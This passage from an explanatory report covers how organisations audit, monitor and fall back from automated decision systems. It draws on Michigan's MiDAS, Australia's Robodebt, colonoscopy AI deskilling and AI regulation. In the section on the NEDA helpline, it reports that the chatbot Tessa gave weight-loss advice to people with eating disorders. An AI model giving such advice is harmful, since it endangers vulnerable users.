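Another remedy is to work out what the system would have done if nobody had stepped in. Schwall and colleagues at Waymo did this in 2020 for more than six million miles, nearly all of them with a safety driver. Of the 47 collisions and other contacts they listed, 18 had happened and 29 came from simulations of what would have followed if the safety driver hadn't taken over. Counting only the 18 would have credited the software with avoiding contacts that the drivers had prevented.

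Testing reviewers with planted errors doesn't measure the errors they have no way to see. A doctor who reviews an AI's prescription reads the history that the AI collected. If the AI never asked about a new medicine, or the patient misunderstood the question, the record will look complete and reassuring, and the doctor will approve it however carefully she reads. The only way to find such errors is to check the record against its source, for example by having a nurse phone a random sample of patients and take the history again. This costs more than reading transcripts, so it makes most sense just before the approval step ends, while the company still has few enough patients to call.

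## Noticing failure and taking the function back

Once the approval step ends, nobody reviews most of the system's decisions, and a failure can look like an improvement. If a weapons scanner stops recognising knives, it raises fewer alarms, the queue moves faster and the guards have less to do. A system can start failing like this long after a successful rollout, because a supplier changes the software, a data feed breaks, a hospital starts admitting sicker patients, or students learn which pocket the scanner misses.

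A sudden drop in alarms therefore deserves as much attention as a sudden rise, and counting alarms takes almost no effort. But a slow decline, or a system that was poor from the first day, won't show up in the count, so someone has to look for errors to detect either problem.

### Random audits

Specialists should keep checking a random sample of the cleared cases after a silent trial ends. These random audits can easily be too small.

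Suppose 1% of a system's decisions are wrong and the organisation audits 20 a week. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so the audit finds an error in only about 18% of weeks. A manager who reads "no errors found" four weeks out of five may well conclude that the system makes no errors.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | 20 audited a week | 100 a week | 299 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
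| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 64% | 99% | almost 100% |

*Chance that a week's audit contains at least one error*

A small audit is still useful if somebody pools the weekly results. Checking twenty decisions a week covers 1,040 a year, which would include about ten errors at a 1% error rate, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. But by then a system that decides 5,000 cases a week has made about 2,600 wrong decisions. It is better to audit heavily for a few weeks after every change and lightly in between.

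Random audits hardly work when the danger is rare. In the courthouse example, 50 of the 989,060 bags that the scanners cleared contained a weapon. Guards who searched 20 cleared bags a week would have about a 5% chance of finding even one in a year. If the scanners' miss rate doubled, that chance would rise only to about 10%.

### Planted cases

Planted cases work better for rare dangers, both before and after launch. Airports use them in threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The software then tells screeners who flag the bag that it was a test, and shows those who clear it what they missed. Supervisors can then see each screener's miss rate on hundreds of threats a year, even though almost no real passenger carries one.

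The fake threats may also keep screeners alert. In a 2005 laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Threat image projection tests the person reading the image but not the machine that produced it. To test an AI scanner, someone has to carry a real knife through it. A hospital can feed invented patients into its sepsis alarm, with a hidden label so that nurses aren't sent to treat them, and a bank can create payments to a sanctioned company and block them before any money moves. Testers should keep varying the cases and shouldn't show them to the supplier.

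They also have to decide in advance how many misses call for action. Suppose a school plants ten weapons a week and its scanner normally misses 5% of them. If a single miss triggers an investigation, the school will investigate in 40% of weeks even though the scanner is working as usual. If it waits for three misses in one week, it will have a false alert about once every 20 months. If the miss rate jumped to 30%, the school would still notice within a week 62% of the time and within two weeks 85% of the time.

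Planted cases can also be harmless. An unemployment agency could file a few dozen honest claims from invented workers and see how many its software flags as fraudulent.

### Appeals, complaints and retests

A successful appeal identifies a wrong decision without a separate audit. People with a strong case are more likely to appeal, so the share of appeals that succeed is usually higher than the error rate across all decisions. A high share is still a good reason to review a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed.

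Appeals reveal only false alarms, because nobody appeals against being cleared. The nearest equivalent for misses is a report from someone who noticed one, as when students in Utica told staff about knives that had got past the scanners. Such reports should go to somebody whose job isn't to defend the system.

When the organisation retests the system after an update, it should compare the results case by case. An update that fixes ten cases and breaks ten others leaves the average unchanged, but one of the new failures may kill somebody. The organisation should also add to its test cases the errors it finds through audits and appeals.

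### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Two of the best-documented failures of automated government decisions, in Michigan and Australia, involved fairly simple rules rather than modern AI. The software checked whether people had claimed too much in benefits, and the harm came from false accusations. These ought to be the easier errors to notice, because the accused person knows about them, but Michigan took almost two years to stop and Australia took more than four.

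Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Before that, employees decided whether a claimant with a suspicious record had lied or made an honest mistake. MiDAS made that decision by itself. According to claimants who later sued, it compared their reports with their employers' records, sent a questionnaire to an online account that many of them no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as fraud. Claimants found to have committed fraud had to repay the overpayment, plus a penalty that could be four times that amount.

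By mid-2015 the system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state later reviewed 22,427 of them. Michigan Building Trades (2017), a union newspaper, reports that 20,965 (93%) of the reviewed cases were not fraud.

The Michigan figure is the share of alarms that were false, not the false-alarm rate, and a high share isn't necessarily disastrous. About 91% of the courthouse scanners' alarms were also false, but a guard opened each bag before anyone accused its owner. Michigan treated the alarm itself as a finding of guilt, without a check like that.

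A simple audit would have been enough to discover the problem. If 93% of findings are wrong, checking two at random will reveal at least one error 99.5% of the time.

Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* attributes the errors to a fault in importing data into MiDAS, the $47 million system, so it often accused people of fraud without all the information it needed. InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* describes a hearing at which a government lawyer disclosed that the state had also run MiDAS on claims going back another six years.

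Appeals gave a clear signal of the failure. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found in February 2016 that only 8% of appeals had ended with the fraud finding upheld. That figure could have greatly exaggerated the problem, but it was almost exactly right. The agency took part in those appeals, so it could have counted the results long before the auditor did. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had failed to notify accused people properly, so they couldn't appeal in time. A low number of appeals may therefore only mean that people don't know about the accusations against them.

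The agency also had a financial reason not to look hard for errors, because it kept the penalties. A lawyer for the claimants told the Guardian, in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that the state was "literally balancing the books" on the backs of its poorest residents. Whatever the officials' motives, thousands of false accusations looked like successful fraud enforcement in the agency's accounts.

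In 2015 the state again required employees to review and issue fraud findings. It re-examined the old cases after federal officials and Michigan congressman Sander Levin raised concerns. But employee involvement did not guarantee a sound decision. The agency then reviewed about 28,000 more cases in which employees had reportedly played some part. By May 2017 it had reversed 47.5% of those it had looked at that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

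WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports that Michigan's unemployment agency finished reviewing more than 62,000 cases in which people had been fined and hadn't appealed, and reversed about 44,000 of them. Some people whose cases were reversed may still have owed money for an honest mistake. The refunds came to more than $20.8 million, as the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) confirms.

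In February 2017, the agency settled a federal lawsuit over the computer's findings. It said at the time that it would continue to delay collecting money while an appeal was pending (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017). In 2022, after Michigan's supreme court ruled that claimants could seek damages, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

### Australia's Robodebt

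Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and each fortnight's benefit depends on what they earned in it. The tax office has only the totals that employers report, often for a whole year. Under the scheme that the press called Robodebt, the Department of Human Services spread each person's total evenly over the fortnights and treated the difference from what the person had reported as a debt.

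Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and correctly claims benefits for the other half. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so under the scheme she would be accused of hiding A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no income.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, investigated Robodebt, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview. Before Robodebt, a mismatch with tax records only started a review. Compliance officers examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt removed the officer and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. It sent about 20,000 letters a week, and the department expected to make around 783,000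 assessments in 2016–17, according to Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017).

The department ran a pilot in May and June 2015, with 1,000 people and then 1,600. Staff did the work by hand because the online system wasn't ready. *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (Attorney-General's Department, 2023) says that about 60% of the people never responded, far more than the budget had assumed. Since the scheme averaged the income of anyone who didn't respond, most of its debts were likely to depend on averaging. The department had already tested averaging in a 2014 analysis, in which just over 95% of the averaged debts differed from the amounts that staff calculated manually, though some of the differences may have been small.

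Nobody evaluated the pilot properly. In September 2016 the department went from a limited release covering about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to claim debts from 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online programme.

The warnings had started before the pilot and continued for almost five years.

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
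| Late 2014 | Government lawyers doubt that averaging fits the law | Officials leave averaging out of the proposal that goes to Cabinet |
| Mid-2015 | Most people in the pilot don't respond | The written brief for the department's head goes no further |
| Early 2016 | A compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, tells managers that the process can't gather the information it needs | The full launch goes ahead in September |
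| December 2016 | Newspapers and the national welfare council report false debts | The department renames and adjusts the scheme, and ministers defend it |
| From 2017 | Tribunal members rule that averaging alone can't prove a debt | The department corrects those cases and keeps averaging |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice says averaging isn't permissible | Nobody finalises the advice or acts on it |
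| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, rejects averaging | The government stops relying on it alone in November |

The government had counted on saving A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this scheme, so stopping it would have left a budget shortfall. The department's figures also made the scheme look accurate. It said that about 80% of its early letters had ended in a debt, and denied that the other 20% were errors. But the 80% included every averaged debt that the recipient hadn't disproved. The department was treating the system's output as the correct answer, which is the same mistake as counting a sepsis alarm's misses from records in which nobody looked for sepsis.

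Outside scrutiny made things worse for a while. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, investigated the scheme in early 2017. According to the Royal Commission, two departments deceived his office. His April report accepted that the debts were accurate on the available information, and ministers cited it for the next two years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

In early 2017 the department also restored a manual step before it raised each averaged debt. That didn't make the debts lawful, because the staff were applying the same rule. A person checking the rule's answer needs the power to reject it and some independent evidence to judge it by, such as a payslip.

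In 2020 the government agreed to repay A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to write off A$1.751 billion in debts. The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". By July 2017 the minister in charge knew of at least two people who had died by suicide and whose families named the scheme as a factor.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the Royal Commission. It found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading officials from another department in 2015 and the other by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. Deliberate deception therefore explains part of why the scheme lasted, but most of the people who ignored a warning didn't need to lie to do so.

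Compensation has taken even longer. The government paid out about A$112 million in 2022 and will pay another A$475 million under a settlement that a court approved on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reports that about 125,000 people will share the A$475 million. Beach's (2026) judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* lists a "fiasco in public administration" among its subjects.

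The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a body with the power to audit automated decisions and a system for bringing important tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention. Reporting rulings this way might have ended the scheme two years sooner, but only if the officials who received them had been willing to act.

### The helpline that closed too soon

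Australia could have stopped Robodebt at any time without endangering anyone, because debt collection can be delayed. Shutting down a service for people with eating disorders can put them in danger, because they often need help right away.

In May 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, closed the helpline it had run for more than 20 years and promoted a chatbot called Tessa. Nearly 70,000 people had used the helpline in 2022, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*.

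The evidence for Tessa was better than most. Researchers designed it to take people through a prevention course using prewritten replies, and in a randomised trial with about 700 women it reduced their worries about weight. But the trial tested an earlier version of Tessa, and tested it as a short course rather than a service for anyone who might call a helpline. Michigan Public (2023) reports that AI features added later caused Tessa to give weight-loss advice, which can be dangerous for people with eating disorders. Sharon Maxwell, who had had an eating disorder, discovered this by chatting with it. NEDA could have found the fault in an afternoon by retesting the chatbot after the change.

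*National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot it planned to use* (Morris, 2023) reports that NEDA took Tessa offline less than a week after announcing that it would replace the helpline staff. By then, however, NEDA had no helpline to send people back to.

A NEDA official told Gizmodo that Tessa was "simply a different program" and that the helpline had outlived its purpose. The helpline did have problems, since its volunteers were dealing with more and more people in crisis. But if Tessa was never meant to do the helpline's job, NEDA had closed the helpline with nothing to replace it. Keeping it open for a few more months would have meant paying some wages, but callers would have had somewhere to go.

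### The ironies of automation

Even if an organisation keeps its staff, they may lose the ability to do the job well. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in "Ironies of Automation", her widely cited 1983 paper on factories and power plants.

Bainbridge argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts they couldn't work out how to automate, which are often the hardest. They also ask the operator to watch the machine for faults, although after about half an hour people can't keep paying close attention to a screen where almost nothing happens. When the operator has to take over, something unusual has probably gone wrong. Handling it takes more skill than the ordinary job did, and the operator has had less practice.

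The first people to supervise an automated system learned their skills by doing the work. Their successors will not have done it, so a human fallback that works well in the first year may be useless by the tenth. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the largest investment in operator training.

Some skills fade faster than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and turned off much of the automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were and recognising failed instruments. If other jobs are similar, staff who still remember the steps of a procedure may have lost some of the judgement needed to make it work.

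### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Doctors have recently tested whether AI has this effect on them. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI for spotting growths. The AI was on for some days and off for others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

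| Examinations without AI | Number | With at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |

The drop of six percentage points could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. With the AI switched on, the rate was 25.3%, no better than before the doctors had it. Marcin Romańczyk, who led the study, was surprised by the result and suspected overreliance (Rogelberg, 2025).

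Other explanations are possible. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, that the two groups of patients differed, and that the detection rates were low from the start. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but not for how busy the doctors were. The number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

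Doctors with an average of 27 years' experience also seem unlikely to lose a skill in three months. A change in attention seems more likely, since a doctor who expects the AI to draw a box around each growth may search less actively on days when it is off. The result is the same for patients seen on those days, but the cause matters to a manager because attention may recover within days, while a lost skill takes retraining.

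Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such drop. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of examinations before they had the AI and in 27.2% after it was gone. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI, but didn't clearly keep the improvement afterwards.

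The Norwegian study is stronger because the researchers planned it in advance and covered a longer period. It doesn't refute the Polish one, though, because its margin of error for experienced doctors still allows for a fall to about 23%. The results would fit a small loss of skill in both countries, or a real loss in Poland and none in Norway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, had found that the Polish study was the only direct evidence on the question. Two studies aren't enough for a hospital to assume that its own doctors will keep their skills or lose them.

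### What a fallback needs

A fallback has to handle the system's current volume of work. Suppose nurses used to check every patient every four hours, and the hospital moved to every eight after it bought a sepsis alarm. If the alarm fails one evening, the nurses have to make twice as many checks that night. The plan should specify where the extra nurses will come from, or which patients won't get the extra checks. When the Robodebt website failed to cope, the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to answer questions.

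The people in the plan also need practice. They can get it by handling a random tenth of the cases without the system's help, which also keeps the human baseline up to date. The Polish centres' AI-free days did both. If the system is clearly better than the staff, though, this gives some patients worse care, so practising on stored cases or in a simulator is fairer. A clinic would need about 820 colonoscopies before and another 820 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a decline as large as the Polish one, so smaller clinics would have to pool their results.

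A rehearsal tests whether staff can notice a failure and take the function back. The organisation switches the system off for a day, times how long staff take to get the old procedure running, and plants dangerous cases to see how many they catch. The first rehearsal may fail for simple reasons, such as a metal detector with a flat battery or a form that nobody can find. The organisation should announce that rehearsal in advance and have extra staff on hand. It should run later ones unannounced, because real failures come without warning.

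A contract can prevent a buyer from dropping a system that fails. Evolv's multi-year contracts are one reason schools kept scanners that had disappointed them. A buyer should insist on the right to cancel without penalty if the system fails an agreed test, and to get its records back in a form other software can read. It should also be able to turn off the system's decisions and keep using the rest of the software. Michigan put employees back in charge of fraud findings in 2015 but kept using MiDAS to run unemployment claims. Bridge Michigan reports that replacing MiDAS required a $78 million contract and was expected to take two years.

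Keeping trained staff, rehearsing and negotiating better terms all cost money, and sometimes they will use up the savings from the AI system. When they do, those savings came from going without a fallback, and the organisation should compare them with the harm it would face when the system fails.

Finally, somebody has to be able to stop the system. In Australia, a compliance officer, government lawyers and tribunal members all saw that something was wrong with the scheme, but none of them could end it, and the people who could end it had promised that it would save money. An organisation should name one person, and a deputy for nights and holidays, who can withdraw the system's authority without asking anyone. That person should get the audit results directly from the auditors, and their pay and budget shouldn't depend on keeping the system running.

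Staff shouldn't have to rely on courage alone to stop the system, so the gates that withdraw its authority should provide a backup. Going back one stage, to human approval of each action, is often better than switching the system off, because staff keep whatever help it still gives. People who can stop the system with little disruption will also do so sooner, though they will sometimes be wrong. An unnecessary day of manual work is acceptable if it means failures are stopped sooner, as long as staff can still do the work.

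## What laws and standards require before a handover

In some fields, silent trials, written gates and rehearsed fallbacks are voluntary, and a buyer can legally start using a system the day it arrives. Laws in other fields require part of this work, and California's driverless permits and Utah's prescription pilots also require the handover to happen in stages.

| | What to show before launch | Who judges it | Tests in the place of use | Monitoring after launch |
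|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | Test results, with benefits and harms compared with the current process | The agency itself | Tests have to reflect real conditions | Required |
| EU "high-risk" AI, from December 2027 | Accuracy and risk controls that meet limits set beforehand | Usually the developer | Not required | Required of developer and user |
| US medical devices | Usually, that the device is as safe and effective as one already on sale | The Food and Drug Administration | Not required at each hospital | Makers and hospitals report serious harm |
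| Large US banks | That the model is sound and its predictions match what happens | The bank's own experts | Recommended | Recommended |

None of the four sets a general maximum for the miss rate. They mostly specify who has to look at the evidence and when.

### US federal agencies

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda on how federal agencies should use and buy AI. Neither covers national security systems.

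OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) defines a use of AI as "high-impact" if the output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. OMB lists many uses that it presumes are high-impact, including safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, medical diagnosis, sanctions enforcement, and weapons detection by law enforcement.

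Before launching such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official who has seen the reviewer's comments must accept the risk in writing. After launch, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators, keep suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, let people appeal.

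The signature usefully makes a named person responsible for the decision, but an official could sign for a scanner that misses 40% of knives as long as the paperwork is complete. The assessment has to compare the AI's expected benefits with the existing process, but OMB accepts "qualitative analysis" in place of measurements, so the comparison may not include a measured human baseline.

The second memorandum, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), has better rules on evidence. Agencies must, to the greatest extent practicable, test products before they award a contract. When they evaluate a system independently, they must use their own data, which should resemble the live cases and stay hidden from the seller. Contracts must let agencies repeat the evaluation regularly, for example every three months. OMB encourages agencies to require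 sellers to restore the previous version if a new one fails to meet the standard. A city or school district could copy these terms into its own contracts.

Pilot programs are exempt from the minimum practices if they are small and short and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. People affected should be able to opt out when possible. The exemption makes sense for a silent trial, which doesn't affect the public. It is harder to defend for a pilot in which the AI makes real decisions, because the agency knows least about the system at that stage.

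A chief AI officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Otherwise, agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document their compliance or stop using the AI.

### How agencies met the deadline

In their 2025 inventories, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI and classed 445 as high-impact. Most agencies published these inventories a few months before the deadline. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 45 of the 445 with testing in place and 82 with it in progress. Agencies left the question about testing blank for the other 318. A blank doesn't prove that nobody tested the system, and some of the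 445 hadn't launched yet.

The trade news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline. According to its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Veterans Affairs completed every required field for its 90 high-impact uses in operation and retired four others or moved them back to development. GovExec (2026) reports that the department's high-impact list includes software that looks for unusual behaviour and acts on it automatically. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review wasn't finished. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update.

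The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency complied instead by reclassifying three systems as no longer high-impact. Two of these were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, so the agencies may well have been right.

Some earlier changes are more worrying. Brookings identified 32 uses that agencies had counted as risky in 2024 but not in 2025. Nine were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and the 32 included software that sorts threats for FBI field offices. In more than half of the cases, agencies justified the change by saying the AI wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision. But software that sorts threats influences which ones an agent reads last or doesn't read at all.

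Agencies also decided that another 110 uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision. That test would be harder to evade but would also cover many harmless systems.

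Human oversight may be the hardest requirement to keep. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would instead give AI agents minimal permissions and monitor them continuously. Minimal permissions limit the damage an agent can do by acting wrongly, but they don't help when an agent assigned to detect intruders misses one.

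### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These are either systems used in listed fields, such as hiring, policing, emergency medical triage and the running of critical infrastructure, or AI built into products that already need outside safety checks under EU law, such as lifts.

The developer must test a high-risk system before selling it, using measures and thresholds chosen in advance. It must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions and design the system so that people can oversee it. Setting the thresholds before the results arrive is a safeguard, but the developer chooses them. In most of the listed fields, the developer also certifies its own compliance.

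The Act calls an organisation that uses the system a deployer. A deployer must follow the instructions and assign oversight to trained people with the authority to intervene. It must keep logs for at least six months. If it sees a serious risk, it must suspend the system and tell the developer and the authorities. Public bodies and some companies must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. But a deployer could meet every duty without any local validation, such as measuring the miss rate on its own cases.

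These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed fields and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect.

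That is a fair reason to delay the developers' duties, since a company can't easily prove "appropriate" accuracy before anyone has agreed what it means. It is a weaker reason to delay the deployers' duties, because an organisation doesn't need a technical standard to keep logs or put a trained person in charge. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the part of the Act containing the deployers' duties as postponed.

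### Medical devices in the United States

Well over 90% of AI medical devices in the United States reached the market through 510(k) clearance. The maker must show the FDA that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and any difference in technology must leave it as safe and effective. The FDA can ask for tests on patients but often accepts laboratory tests or results on stored images.

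This process saves makers from proving the same things again for each small improvement. But small differences add up. If each of five devices differs slightly from the one before, the fifth may have little in common with the first, which might be the only one anyone tested thoroughly. Muehlematter and colleagues (2023) found that more than a third of the AI devices they studied had a predicate that didn't use AI.

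*Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) examined 521 FDA-authorised AI devices. It found no published results from tests on real patients' data for 226 of them (43%). Only 22 had been through a randomised trial.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) found that 60 of 950 devices had a total of 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without reported clinical testing were more likely to be recalled.

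This doesn't prove that more testing would have prevented the recalls. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, so something about those companies, or how widely hospitals use their products, must also matter. The 890 devices without a recall aren't necessarily accurate either, because makers and hospitals have to report deaths and serious injuries only if someone connects the harm to the device.

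The FDA has a good way to handle software updates. It can approve a maker's plan that lists future changes to the software and the tests each new version must pass. The maker can then release those versions without applying again.

Some clinical software never goes through the FDA. Epic's first sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals without clearance, at a time when companies could argue that software advising a clinician wasn't a medical device. In 2022 the FDA said in guidance that software that raises an alarm for sepsis is one, and in 2024 it authorised an AI sepsis test from another company, Prenosis. But FDA authorisation covers the whole country, so it could not have shown that Michigan and Emory needed very different alert scores, and no rule requires each hospital to test a device on its own patients.

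### Banks

Banks have had guidance on testing their models for longer than most organisations have. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another regulator told banks, in guidance called SR 11-7, to have models validated by people who hadn't built them. The guidance covered credit scoring, and banks also applied it to software that looks for money laundering. Examiners criticised banks that didn't follow it.

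In April 2026, the regulators replaced the earlier guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps most of the good advice. Banks should normally validate a model before its first use, compare its predictions with what actually happened, and keep monitoring it. They should do the same for models they buy, even if the seller won't reveal the code. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it should limit how it uses the model or watch it more closely.

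But examiners will no longer criticize a bank just for ignoring the new guidance. They can still act if poor testing leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. A bank that wants an agent to close money-laundering alerts therefore has to work out its own tests. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, says in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

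The guidance also excludes software that only follows fixed rules, as does OMB's definition of AI. The EU's definition is similar. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used a simple averaging rule, would probably have fallen outside all three. An organisation that sorts its systems by technology will miss cases like this, so it is safer to sort them by the harm an error would cause.

### What a safety case looks like

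Other industries, including nuclear power and railways, often use a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, applies this idea to self-driving vehicles. It requires the maker to state its safety claims, explain why they are true and provide the evidence, and an independent assessor checks the result. It doesn't set a required number of test miles or a maximum crash rate.

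A small part of a safety case for a driverless taxi might look like this.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | After a crash, the car stays still while anyone is touching it or under it |
| Argument | The sensors detect a person anywhere around or under the car, and the software keeps the brakes on if they detect someone or if a sensor is damaged |
| Evidence | 299 varied crash tests with dummies, in which the car never moved |

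The tests give 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that the car would move in no more than about 1% of similar crashes. But a good assessor would also ask which sensor can detect a person under the car. If none can, the argument fails, and the tests probably didn't include a dummy there. If someone at Cruise had asked that question, its car might not have dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

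UL 4600 also connects monitoring to the company's safety claims. To monitor the claim that a car stays still after a collision until a person confirms that nobody is in danger, the company could count how often a car moves before that confirmation. If this happens even once, the company has to reconsider the claim, whether or not anyone was hurt.

The standard criticism of safety cases is that people who set out to show a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, has made this argument for years. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its operators had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for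 over 30 years, and had left about 40% of the identified hazards open.

Defenders of safety cases say the remedy is to have someone independent try to prove the argument wrong, but this can fail too. The Nimrod safety-case project had an independent adviser, which approved the work without reading the reports.

According to the Federal Reserve, "effective challenge" requires challengers with enough expertise to find problems, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get something changed. They also need time to read the documents. An organisation can test its challengers much as it tests people who approve an AI's decisions, by planting a serious flaw in a draft safety case and seeing whether they find it.

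### One pilot at the controls

Airliners in Europe fly with two pilots. Manufacturers have proposed letting one of them sleep for up to two and a half hours during the cruise while the other flies alone. Automation would have to do some of the sleeping pilot's work, including catching the flying pilot's mistakes and detecting if that pilot collapses.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) paid Dutch and German aerospace centres to study whether flying with one pilot at the controls would be as safe as flying with two. The researchers reviewed earlier studies, surveyed and interviewed people in the industry, and put crews in A320 and A350 simulators. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

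In an earlier simulator study, pilots took about 90 seconds on average to notice that the colleague in the next seat was incapacitated. A pilot can see a colleague sweating or closing their eyes, and can ask a question if something seems odd. Cameras and heart monitors weren't accurate enough to match a human colleague, especially when a pilot was only partly impaired.

The researchers also found no replacement for the second pilot's checks. In one simulated emergency, a pilot flying alone made a mistake in choosing an airport to divert to, and the crew corrected it only after the second pilot returned to the cockpit. Waking the second pilot isn't a quick solution either, because people can think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking. Under the trial procedure, the woken pilot had to stay out of decisions for 15 minutes, but most crews found this hard to follow in an emergency.

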